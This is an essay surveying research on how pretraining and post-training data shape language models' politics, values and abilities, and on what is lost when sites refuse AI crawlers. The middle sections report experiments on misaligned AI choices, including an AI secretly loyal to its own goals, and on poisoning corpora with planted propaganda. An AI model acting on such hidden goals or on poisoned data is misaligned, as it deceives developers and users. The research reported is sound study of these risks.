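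Whether other text fills the gap depends on how much of it there is, and there is plenty of general political opinion in English. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured where documents in four training corpora stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The researchers took the corpora from three model families whose training data overlap as little as possible, yet the corpora had very similar politics, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). They differed somewhat in how strongly they leaned to one side on economic and foreign policy. If a developer can swap one huge web collection for another and get nearly the same politics, one newspaper's withdrawal will make little difference.

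Li and colleagues found that state media, defined broadly to include independent public media, supply a larger share of pages in some small languages than in English. They supply between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian and 6.8% of Māori. All of those Māori pages come from independent public media. If those few outlets withdrew, a developer would struggle to find more Māori journalism and would have to repeat other Māori text, translate text into Māori or train on less text.

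### Why matching politics doesn't settle the cause

Ceron and colleagues also compared the politics of corpora with those of the models trained on them. They sampled about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and used language models to sort them by political leaning. They found that 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1, and the rest were neutral or not political. In the examples the Olmo team used for the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 6.28 to 1, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

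The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave the models each statement in 72 versions, 30 times per version, to limit the effect of any one odd answer. Across the eight issues, the models' stances and those in their training data had an average correlation of 0.88.

That is a close match, but it covers only eight issues, and for one of the models, Pythia, the correlation was weaker (0.66) and not statistically significant. A bigger problem is that the corpora are so similar that Olmo's stances would probably also correlate well with Pythia's corpus, which Olmo was not trained on. A high correlation therefore can't show that a particular corpus gave a model its politics. Language models also did the sorting, and they may share the leanings of the models being tested. Ceron and colleagues call the correlations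 "associative rather than causal".

To find the cause, someone has to change the corpus, train again and see whether the model changes.

### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worried that models learn how an AI behaves partly from stories and articles in which AIs lie or seize power. They compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The training texts differed mainly in what they contained about AI.

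The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developer's goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misalignment score was how often the model picked the bad option.

Tice and colleagues generated two sets of documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. Each document shows an AI in a similar situation, behaving well in one set and badly in the other. They generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

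| Corpus | Misalignment score, scenarios with matching documents | Misalignment score, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The corpus contained an average of about 2,800 examples of good behaviour for each of those scenarios, which makes the fall from 45% to 9% look less impressive. But the score fell just as steeply on the other scenarios, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

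Adding text worked much better than removing it. The team removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that the filter flagged and repeated others to fill the space. This lowered the score by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples equal to about 1% of the training text lowered it by 36. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with no examples of AIs in difficult situations doesn't learn what a good choice looks like.

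These models are small by current standards, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from doing real work. But the four models show that a fairly small share of a corpus can strongly affect a model's behaviour, which correlations can't show.

These experiments don't show that an outsider could do the same. The experimenters wrote the documents, decided how many to include, spread them throughout training and controlled everything else in the mixture. An outsider controls at most the documents. To supply 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, an outsider would need about 59 billion tokens, 16 times the number available from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and the developer would have to use them all.

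### Adding a state's text to a model

Waight and colleagues tested text that an actual outsider had produced. They took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. Each version then went through standard post-training in English.

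After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and part from the scripts. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

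The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was weaker in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and weaker again in Korean.

This experiment probably overstates the articles' effect in a normal corpus, where they make up a small fraction of the text and are mixed with everything else. In the experiment, the model read them in one block near the end of training. Nobody outside the companies can run the experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in GPT-3.5's answers. They asked it the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time.

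The researchers then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the national language than in English. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weak on its own, but it is more convincing alongside the experiment. Waight and colleagues also report that their tests of commercial models gave the same results on newer models.

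### Which training stage sets a model's values

Post-training usually consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. If either could easily overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, control over the pretraining data would have little effect on the model's values.

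Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both parts. They asked 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, and recorded whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Fine-tuning changed the answers greatly and quickly. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but more supportive when trained on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Each time, the model moved towards the most common stance in the examples, though the makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

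Preference training then changed very little, because the better and worse answers in the usual datasets mostly differ in style or length. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some training methods shifted the model's stances.

A team at Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. It gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models. The two sets of models behaved about the same on most of the safety tests, so reinforcement learning (preference training and other training by reward) seems to have added little to these safety properties. The team warns that this may not hold for other models.

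Neither study separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues started from finished base models, and the Gemini comparison shows only that the two stages together were enough to produce the result. Measuring what the corpus contributes would require giving the same post-training to models pretrained on different corpora.

### Effects that last and effects that fade

Tice and colleagues trained their four models on about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training. When then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text scored 34% and the one with the good examples scored 9%, so the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

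Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs scored better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned a clear representation of it. If so, an outsider who removes offensive text from a corpus may not improve the final model.

In other experiments, the effects mostly faded. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could plant text in a corpus to make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text had a clear effect even when it made up 0.001% of the corpus. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, and larger models kept proportionally less of it than smaller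 ones.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the closest case to a group of outsiders trying to change a model's values. The authors' organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, wants AI to take animal welfare into account. They trained an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 generated documents that present concern for animals as part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions and answers with a similar message. The documents worked far better at first, though they also contained many more tokens. The advantage was gone after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples.

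| Experiment | What the score measures | Before ordinary post-training: comparison model / model with added text | After: comparison model / model with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Choosing the misaligned action | 45% / 9% | 34% / 9% |
| Graf and colleagues, 0.001% of corpus | Favouring the promoted company | 52.5% / 63.7% | 51.3% / 53.6% |
| Graf and colleagues, 0.1% of corpus | Favouring the promoted company | 52.5% / 71.5% | 51.3% / 54.0% |
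| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion towards animals | 40% / 77% | 51.7% / 52.2% |

The amount of text may explain part of the difference. Relative to the corpus, Tice and colleagues added ten times as much as Graf and colleagues did at their higher dose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the order of training may also matter, since they added their documents after post-training. The content of post-training probably matters too. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that were mostly about harmful requests from users, so little in them would have changed how the model handled deception or power.

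Studies disagree about whether good examples work as well when they are added late in training. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of training gave nearly the full benefit, with a score of 15.2% after post-training compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that late additions achieve much less. They attached short comments to about a tenth of their training documents, written in the voice of an assistant that follows a set of principles. A model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on these comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered. A model trained on them only near the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model trained without them. Starting early improved avoidance of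 risky choices by about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 points in the larger one.

The two teams used different tests, which may be why they disagree. Late examples may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, while changing its general priorities may take longer. Minder and colleagues also found that much of the benefit depended on post-training with answers in the same voice. Without those answers, the model had learned the values but applied them less well when it acted as an assistant.

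A change to the corpus can therefore survive post-training, but whether it does depends largely on how the developer carries out that training. The change probably survives best on subjects that post-training hardly covers. The scripted Chinese articles still affected answers in Chinese after post-training in English. Developers surely have far fewer fine-tuning examples in Māori or Uyghur than in English, so the corpus may have more influence in those languages. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

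### What 100 million tokens can change

Suppose the speakers of a small language have an archive of 100 million tokens of newspapers, radio transcripts and letters, and a developer has a corpus of 15 trillion. The archive's share is

100 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.0007%

By the mixture formula, adding or removing an archive this small barely changes the corpus. The 1% that Tice and colleagues added would be 150 billion tokens here, or 1,500 such archives. The archive will almost certainly not affect whether the model lies to its users or helps with a cyberattack.

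Now suppose that the corpus contains only 125 million tokens in that language, and that the archive supplies 80% of them. If the speakers withdraw it, 25 million tokens remain, perhaps mostly religious translations and badly translated web pages. The model will write the language worse, and it may lose the dialects, the usual forms of address and local place names. The archive is still only 0.0007% of the whole corpus, so it has almost no influence on the model's general conduct, but it strongly affects how the model uses this language.

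An archive's share of the training text on a subject can differ from its share of the text in a language. If 2 million of the archive's tokens deal with a 19th-century land confiscation and the rest of the corpus contains 200,000 tokens about it, the archive supplies 91% of the text on that subject. If the rest of the corpus instead contains 20 million tokens about it, written by historians in English, the archive supplies only 9%. The model may then give the community's account when asked in the community's language and the historians' account when asked in English. Waight and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Chinese.

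The lowest dose of planted text that Graf and colleagues tested would equal 150 million tokens in this corpus, only one and a half times the size of the archive. But their planted text consisted of 40 short passages, repeated many times, that all made the same point. An archive by thousands of writers covers many subjects and contains contradictory views.

A community is at a disadvantage compared with a ministry. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence if it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. A community's archive may meet the conditions on quantity and language, but its owners would have to give up their differences of opinion to match a government's consistency.

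### Withdrawing, adding and taking part

Withdrawing data is the weakest way to change a model's values, though it may be the right choice for other reasons, such as keeping sacred knowledge private. The model is still shaped by the remaining text, which the community doesn't control. In the land example, withdrawing the archive would leave only the historians' version. Removing data may not work even for a developer, who can remove anything it likes. The same team at Google DeepMind reports that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often leaves the trait in the model.

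Adding text does more, especially if the developer agrees to use it late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens in the final stage, only five times the size of the archive. If Minder and colleagues are right, late additions won't change a model's deeper priorities, but few communities are asking to change those. Adding text late may be enough to get a people's history described fairly, though the developer would still decide what training came afterwards.

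Taking part in post-training may give a small group the most influence for its effort, because post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining ones. If a community wrote 20,000 good example conversations and a developer added them to a set like the 2.15 million that Tice and colleagues used, the community's examples would make up almost 1% of the total. To reach 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus, the community would have to write 150 billion tokens. No experiment shows that 20,000 examples would be enough to change a model's values, but Bhatia and colleagues found that models quickly pick up stances from fine-tuning examples. The obstacle is that most people have no access to post-training, although the Swiss residents who voted on the Apertus charter had some.

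Outsiders can help evaluate models without asking permission. Brazilek and Tidmarsh published ANIMA, the test they had used to measure compassion towards animals. It has grown from 26 questions to 115, and covers such things as whether a model notices harm to animals when the user hasn't mentioned it. Anyone can run it with Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. It still has weaknesses, since another language model marks the answers and the organisation hasn't yet checked those marks against human experts' judgement.

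A test can change a model indirectly, because developers train towards the tests they care about. The Olmo team also used its tests to guide its mixture weights, so a test can affect the corpus as well as post-training. The speakers in the example could write a few hundred questions about their language and history and publish each new model's results. They could do this without a licence or a lawsuit, and without handing over their archive. A developer could ignore the results, or train a model on the questions without teaching it much else about the language or history.

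### Who should shape a model's values

The best argument for giving outsiders influence is that somebody shapes a model's values anyway. The WildChat and Alpaca datasets changed models' answers on immigration, though their compilers didn't intend this. Ceron and colleagues consider real political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance would mean making room for defences of Nazism. If a model will have leanings about a people, that people has a better claim to influence them than an engineer who happened to pick a dataset, and its members will often know more about the subject.

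The main objection is that states and interest groups can use the same means, and often have more money and better organisation. Waight and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to do especially well because these governments can coordinate what many outlets publish and fund them without paywalls, whereas many independent publishers now charge readers or refuse crawlers. To compare coverage of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled media and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. A corpus built from whatever is free will contain far more articles that describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia than articles that describe it as annexed.

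Much of this influence doesn't depend on training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examines the sources that appear in seven AI systems' answers. It reports that when people ask in their country's own language, the systems cite state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. A government that fails to get its text into training data may still reach users through retrieval.

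Interest groups raise a similar problem. Many people would be glad if AI models cared more about animals. But the documents that Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated credit their message to respected institutions, which the software picked at random from a list. These appeals to authority worked especially well. A meat producers' association could generate 2,500 documents with the opposite message just as cheaply. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that others could use the method to instil undesirable values. They call for developers to disclose such interventions and for a range of affected groups to help choose the values.

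Some developers already try to counter state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian text for a model of European languages. The paper argues that Russian law punishes people for expressing certain views, for example on gay rights, so the text that remains online doesn't show what Russians think. This is a good reason not to treat the web as a fair sample of opinion. The paper also cites a list of Russian state-linked sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. A developer that filtered by such a list would be relying on the Latvian government's judgement to limit the Russian government's influence.

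One option is to give a people a say over how models treat its own language and history, but no special say over how models behave in general. That fits what a small archive can realistically achieve, and it would stop a well-funded group from using its heritage to set rules for everyone. But histories overlap, so a community's account of a border dispute also describes its neighbours, who may have their own archive.

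It can also be unclear who speaks for a people. Roughly a tenth of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues counted come from government-controlled outlets. The Chinese government would say that it represents the Uyghurs, and many Uyghurs abroad would strongly disagree. A developer that wants to respect "Uyghur data sovereignty" has to decide whom to listen to. The principles behind Indigenous data sovereignty favour the people over the state, but a company in California couldn't work out from them who represents the people.

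The objection is a strong argument against letting the volume of text determine a model's values, but a much weaker one for keeping communities out, because states and lobby groups can already publish as much as they like and wait for crawlers to collect it. Graf and colleagues warn that smaller languages are especially exposed, since it takes less planted text to dominate them. If developers refused to work with communities for fear of propaganda, the training data in these languages would still include the propaganda but not the communities' own text.

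Developers could reduce the risk by naming the groups they work with and publishing what each one contributed. Ceron and colleagues similarly want the composition of training data documented so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its sources. Public tests allow more scrutiny than added text does. If a community publishes questions about a land confiscation with the answers it considers right, historians and neighbouring peoples can read them and object before any developer acts on them.

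## What a model loses when refused data are left out

Withdrawing a small archive hardly changes how a model behaves, but the model may become less capable if many sites refuse to let their data be used. If the loss in capability is small, developers have little excuse for ignoring refusals, but publishers also have less to bargain with.

### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call this loss the data compliance gap:

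G = S(all) − S(compliant)

S(all) is the test score of a model trained on a whole corpus, and S(compliant) is the score of an otherwise identical model trained on the same corpus without the sites that refuse AI crawlers. If the gap, S(all) − S(compliant), is positive, the refused text helped. The gap for a given corpus varies with the test, the size of the model and the length of training.

The researchers, at two Swiss universities, started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of Common Crawl pages that a classifier had picked for their educational content. They removed every site whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. For a third model they also removed 1,158 news sites, another 4% of the text, to see what would happen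 if all news publishers refused.

| Test | Score from guessing | Full corpus | Refusing sites removed | News sites removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | Varies | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande, working out what a sentence refers to | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
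| Questions about *New York Times* articles | 25 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero. The average gap is −0.3 points, but without the Winogrande test it would be +0.3. Both figures are probably noise.

The result is weaker than it looks. Models this small barely beat guessing on several of the tests, so removing the refused text could hardly lower their scores on those tests. Both models also trained on far less text than either corpus contained, so the compliant corpus was somewhat less varied but still large enough for the training run. Finally, Common Crawl honours refusals, so the "full" corpus was also missing some sites that refused early.

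The researchers found a gap in two kinds of factual knowledge: facts from tables and lists, and false claims worded to mislead a model.

They also found a loss in medicine, using a method that needed less computing. They took a compliant model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with some of the refused text put back. When medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central were restored, the model's score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on claims about science and public health rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, made no consistent difference.

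The amount of text may explain this. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, and Fan and colleagues restored each group in its natural proportion. The compliant corpus had about 4.5 trillion tokens, so news made up roughly 0.02% of the text in this stage, too little to show much about what a large news archive could add.

Refusals also removed less writing than the 8% suggests. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for passages of 50 words or word parts that also appear in *New York Times* articles. The share of documents with such a passage fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because blogs and other sites had reposted the articles. The gap is small partly because much of the refused text stayed in the training data.

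The researchers doubt that the result holds for larger models, which memorise more of their training text, and faster. GPT-4o, a far larger model, correctly answered 89.8% of their *New York Times* questions without seeing the articles, which supports that doubt. Some of the questions may be easy to guess, but a model that scores this high could lose more accuracy when news articles are left out of its training data than one that scores 28.9%.

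### Apertus

Apertus is a larger test of whether a developer can respect refusals and still build a useful model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied current refusals to old crawls, which removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest. They applied the same filter to their mathematical web pages. Because they checked only the domains that supply the most text, a small site could refuse and still end up in the corpus.

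That left plenty of text. The team trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Before post-training, the models compared with others of their time as follows:

| Model | Language understanding, average of six tests | Factual knowledge, average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
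| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |

The small Apertus model kept up with its competitors, but the large one was far behind on factual knowledge. It scored lower there than even OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half its size, though it scored higher than OLMo 2 on exam questions in 44 languages. We would expect this pattern if refusals hurt large models more than small ones.

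But this comparison doesn't measure the compliance gap, because nobody trained a second Apertus with the refused text included. The models also differ in many other ways, including how much of their training text was in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that their two models are unusually close in performance, so something else may have held the larger one back. Both were relatively weak at mathematics and coding after post-training, and the team points out that most competitors had a round of reinforcement learning that Apertus lacked.

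CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that works on Apertus with the two universities, announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The new version handles images and audio, and the team reports better reasoning and tool use. Xu and colleagues describe the same release. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, writes that Apertus is catching up with its rivals but still weak on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

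### Public-domain and openly licensed text

Apertus's developers still assume that owners who have not objected agree to the use of their text. A stricter developer could use only text whose copyright has expired or whose owner has given everyone permission to reuse it. Two large collections of such text now make this possible.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about two trillion tokens of open text in many languages. It includes old books and newspapers, government documents, scientific papers and code. Very little of it overlaps with the usual web corpora, partly because much open material is in PDFs, which web crawls tend to miss.

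Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on the corpus. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a test of grammar in many languages, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%, while guessing would score 50%. A model trained on the corpus seems to learn grammar well but everyday reasoning much less well, at least at this size. Langlais and colleagues say the corpus is only large enough for small models.

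The Common Pile is mostly English. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of data from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out works whose licences forbid commercial use and sources where they suspected "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant.

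Filtering reduced the eight terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens. To train a model on a trillion tokens, the team therefore repeated its best sources six times. Research papers from one collection made up 27% of the mix, and news just 0.04%, even after six repeats. The resulting model, Comma, has 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Training tokens | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
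|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma 7B | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma beat the first Llama model on average because it did better on exam questions and code. It did much worse on questions about everyday situations, probably because few people put an open licence on a blog post about fishing or home repairs. A second version was trained on two trillion tokens by going through the same data mix twice, and it averaged 57.4, compared with 55.8 for Llama 2.

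The comparison with Llama is generous because Llama dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing web text. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison, using identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from a different corpus. Averaged over 11 tests, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57%, compared with 50% for Comma's data and 47% for the English part of Common Corpus.

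Fan and colleagues also used FineWeb-Edu, and removing 8% of it had almost no effect. Honouring refusals thus seems to barely reduce a small model's performance, largely because most sites never refuse, whereas using only openly licensed text lowers its score by about seven points.

One permissive dataset, MixtureVitae, came close, scoring 56% by adding a lot of reasoning exercises and instructions, many of them machine-generated. But almost all of its catching up came from two tests that reward this kind of material. On the other nine, it averaged 59% to FineWeb-Edu's 64%. Kandpal and colleagues avoided machine-generated text because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed writing. A developer who relies on such text may be using the unlicensed writing indirectly.

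The newest model trained entirely on openly licensed text appears to be TinyComma, which *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced in February as part of a method for reducing copyright risk. It has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile. It performs well for its size but worse than the older Comma 7B, which was far behind Qwen3 8B in 2025. No model trained only on openly licensed text is close to the leading systems of 2026.

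An open licence isn't quite consent to AI training either. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one may not have had that use in mind. And a corpus built on expired copyright could include the Passamaquoddy recordings, regardless of the tribe's labels.

### What Norwegian newspapers and books added

In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations asked the government for compensation if developers trained language models on their members' work. The culture ministry asked the National Library to assess the value of that work for training models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which is still unusual because the publishers let the researchers use their text.

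The team built a base corpus of 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended one of 82 billion words that included them. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each, for the same number of steps, and compared them on 28 tasks. The extended corpus raised the average score by 6.7%. To see which texts helped, they then trained copies of the base model further on different parts of the publishers' material:

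| Text added | Words | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.2% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.5% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.4% |

These copies trained for about a sixth longer than the base model, which may explain some of the gains. It can't explain all the differences, because the fiction model had the same extra training and got worse. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, but few of the tests rewarded variety, so the table doesn't show that novels are worthless to developers.

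Newspapers helped most in the Norwegian study, whereas Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news sites without any visible loss. Language probably explains much of the difference. There is so much other text in English that a model can pick up the same facts and phrases elsewhere, but far less is available in Norwegian. The Norwegian team also had paywalled articles and the library's own scans, which a web corpus would mostly lack.

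The publishers' text mattered much less when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. Mistral may have already been trained on enough text. Its training data may also have included similar copyrighted material, but de la Rosa and colleagues couldn't check because its developer hasn't published the corpus. Training on instructions also narrowed the difference.

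The team had always planned to keep the models trained on the publishers' books and newspapers private, but it meant to release the base models. After the results showed that newspapers were valuable training data, some rights holders became less willing to share them and demanded a new reading of the agreements that covered certain newspapers in the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models that it could release, and these performed about as well as the originals.

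### How the loss could grow

Fan and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because many smaller sites repeat what the large refusing ones publish. A simple model shows how long that can last. Suppose that a fact appears on n sites, and that each site refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that the fact disappears from the corpus is

rⁿ

If 8% of sites refuse, a fact that appears on three sites disappears about once in 2,000 cases. If half refuse, it disappears in one case out of eight, and if 90% refuse, in nearly three out of four. Most of the loss comes at high refusal rates, so a gap near zero in January 2025 is little guide to what would happen if refusal became normal. In practice, sites of the same kind tend to refuse together, so more of the loss would come at lower refusal rates than these figures suggest.

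Refusals are still fairly rare. In one count that Lawenda cites, GPTBot was fully blocked on 10.6% of the million most popular sites. An easy-to-use shared token, or more platforms with defaults like Shoptet's, could raise that figure quickly.

If a local newspaper is the only site to report a council's decision to close a school, and it refuses to let its articles be used for training, the decision is missing from the corpus. Big national stories are less likely to be lost, because hundreds of sites repeat them. But repetition takes time, so last month's news has fewer copies than news from five years ago. The loss is probably greatest for news from the weeks before training ended, which none of these experiments tested. Retrieval can fill this gap if the newspaper permits it, so publishers have another reason to treat retrieval and training separately.

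There is good evidence that small, general English models lose little when refused data are left out, at the level of refusal seen in early 2025. There is less evidence for medicine, smaller languages and large models, and it suggests a real loss.

### Which developers pay most

Large models need more text, so a frontier developer may lose more ability than a small one. Two trillion openly licensed tokens are enough for a decent model of a billion parameters but far too few for a large one. The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents its 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources as the largest collection of openly licensed German text. That is about 1% of the number of tokens Apertus was trained on.

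Large companies have more ways to make up for refused data. They can buy licences costing tens of millions of dollars a year, pay people to write new material, and use copies they made before a site refused. A university or start-up that depends on Common Crawl can do little of this. When a site blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, everyone who uses the archive loses the site's new pages, while a company with its own crawler may still be able to fetch them.

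Being open about training data also brings legal risk. Langlais and colleagues list datasets and models that their makers or hosts took down after complaints, including the book collection Books3, a widely used set of mathematics problems, and GEITje, a Dutch language model. Many of the affected developers were independent or belonged to small research groups. A company that keeps its corpus secret is harder to accuse, so the present system rewards developers for hiding what they used.

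Small developers get some help. Common Corpus and the Common Pile are free, and the Apertus team has published its filtering tools, so a newcomer doesn't have to look up a million robots.txt files. The Norwegian results suggest another option, which is to start from a model that a larger company has already trained. The small developer then avoids most of the loss from leaving out refused text. But it can't know whether the larger company respected anyone's refusal, and a model advertised as compliant may get much of its ability from text whose owners never agreed to share it.

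## Whose writing goes missing when some refuse

When the websites that refuse AI training differ from those that don't, refusals change the balance of a corpus as well as its size. A model can then keep its average test scores while learning from a smaller share of careful journalism, or from nothing that a particular people has written about itself. If every website were equally likely to refuse, the corpus would shrink without its balance changing much.

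Suppose that group A supplies a share a of the text and refuses at a rate r_A, while everyone else refuses at a rate r_B. If all sites are the same size and the developer drops every site that refuses, A's new share is

a(1 − r_A) / [a(1 − r_A) + (1 − a)(1 − r_B)]

When both groups refuse equally often, the two rates cancel out and A's share is still a, even if half of all sites refuse.

### Which sites refuse

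Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of the million websites most visited by users of Google's Chrome browser. By September 2025, 10.6% of these sites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. The rate was 25.2% among the top thousand. It was over 14% for news and entertainment sites, but 4.0% for shops.

They then looked at two smaller groups. For 3,668 news outlets, they took ratings of political leaning and factual accuracy from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation. For about 15,200 websites of all kinds, they used an older study of the links that registered US Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter.

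| Sites | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Websites with a politically mixed audience | 18.5% |
| Websites shared mostly by Democrats | 7.3% |
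| Websites shared mostly by Republicans | 7.0% |

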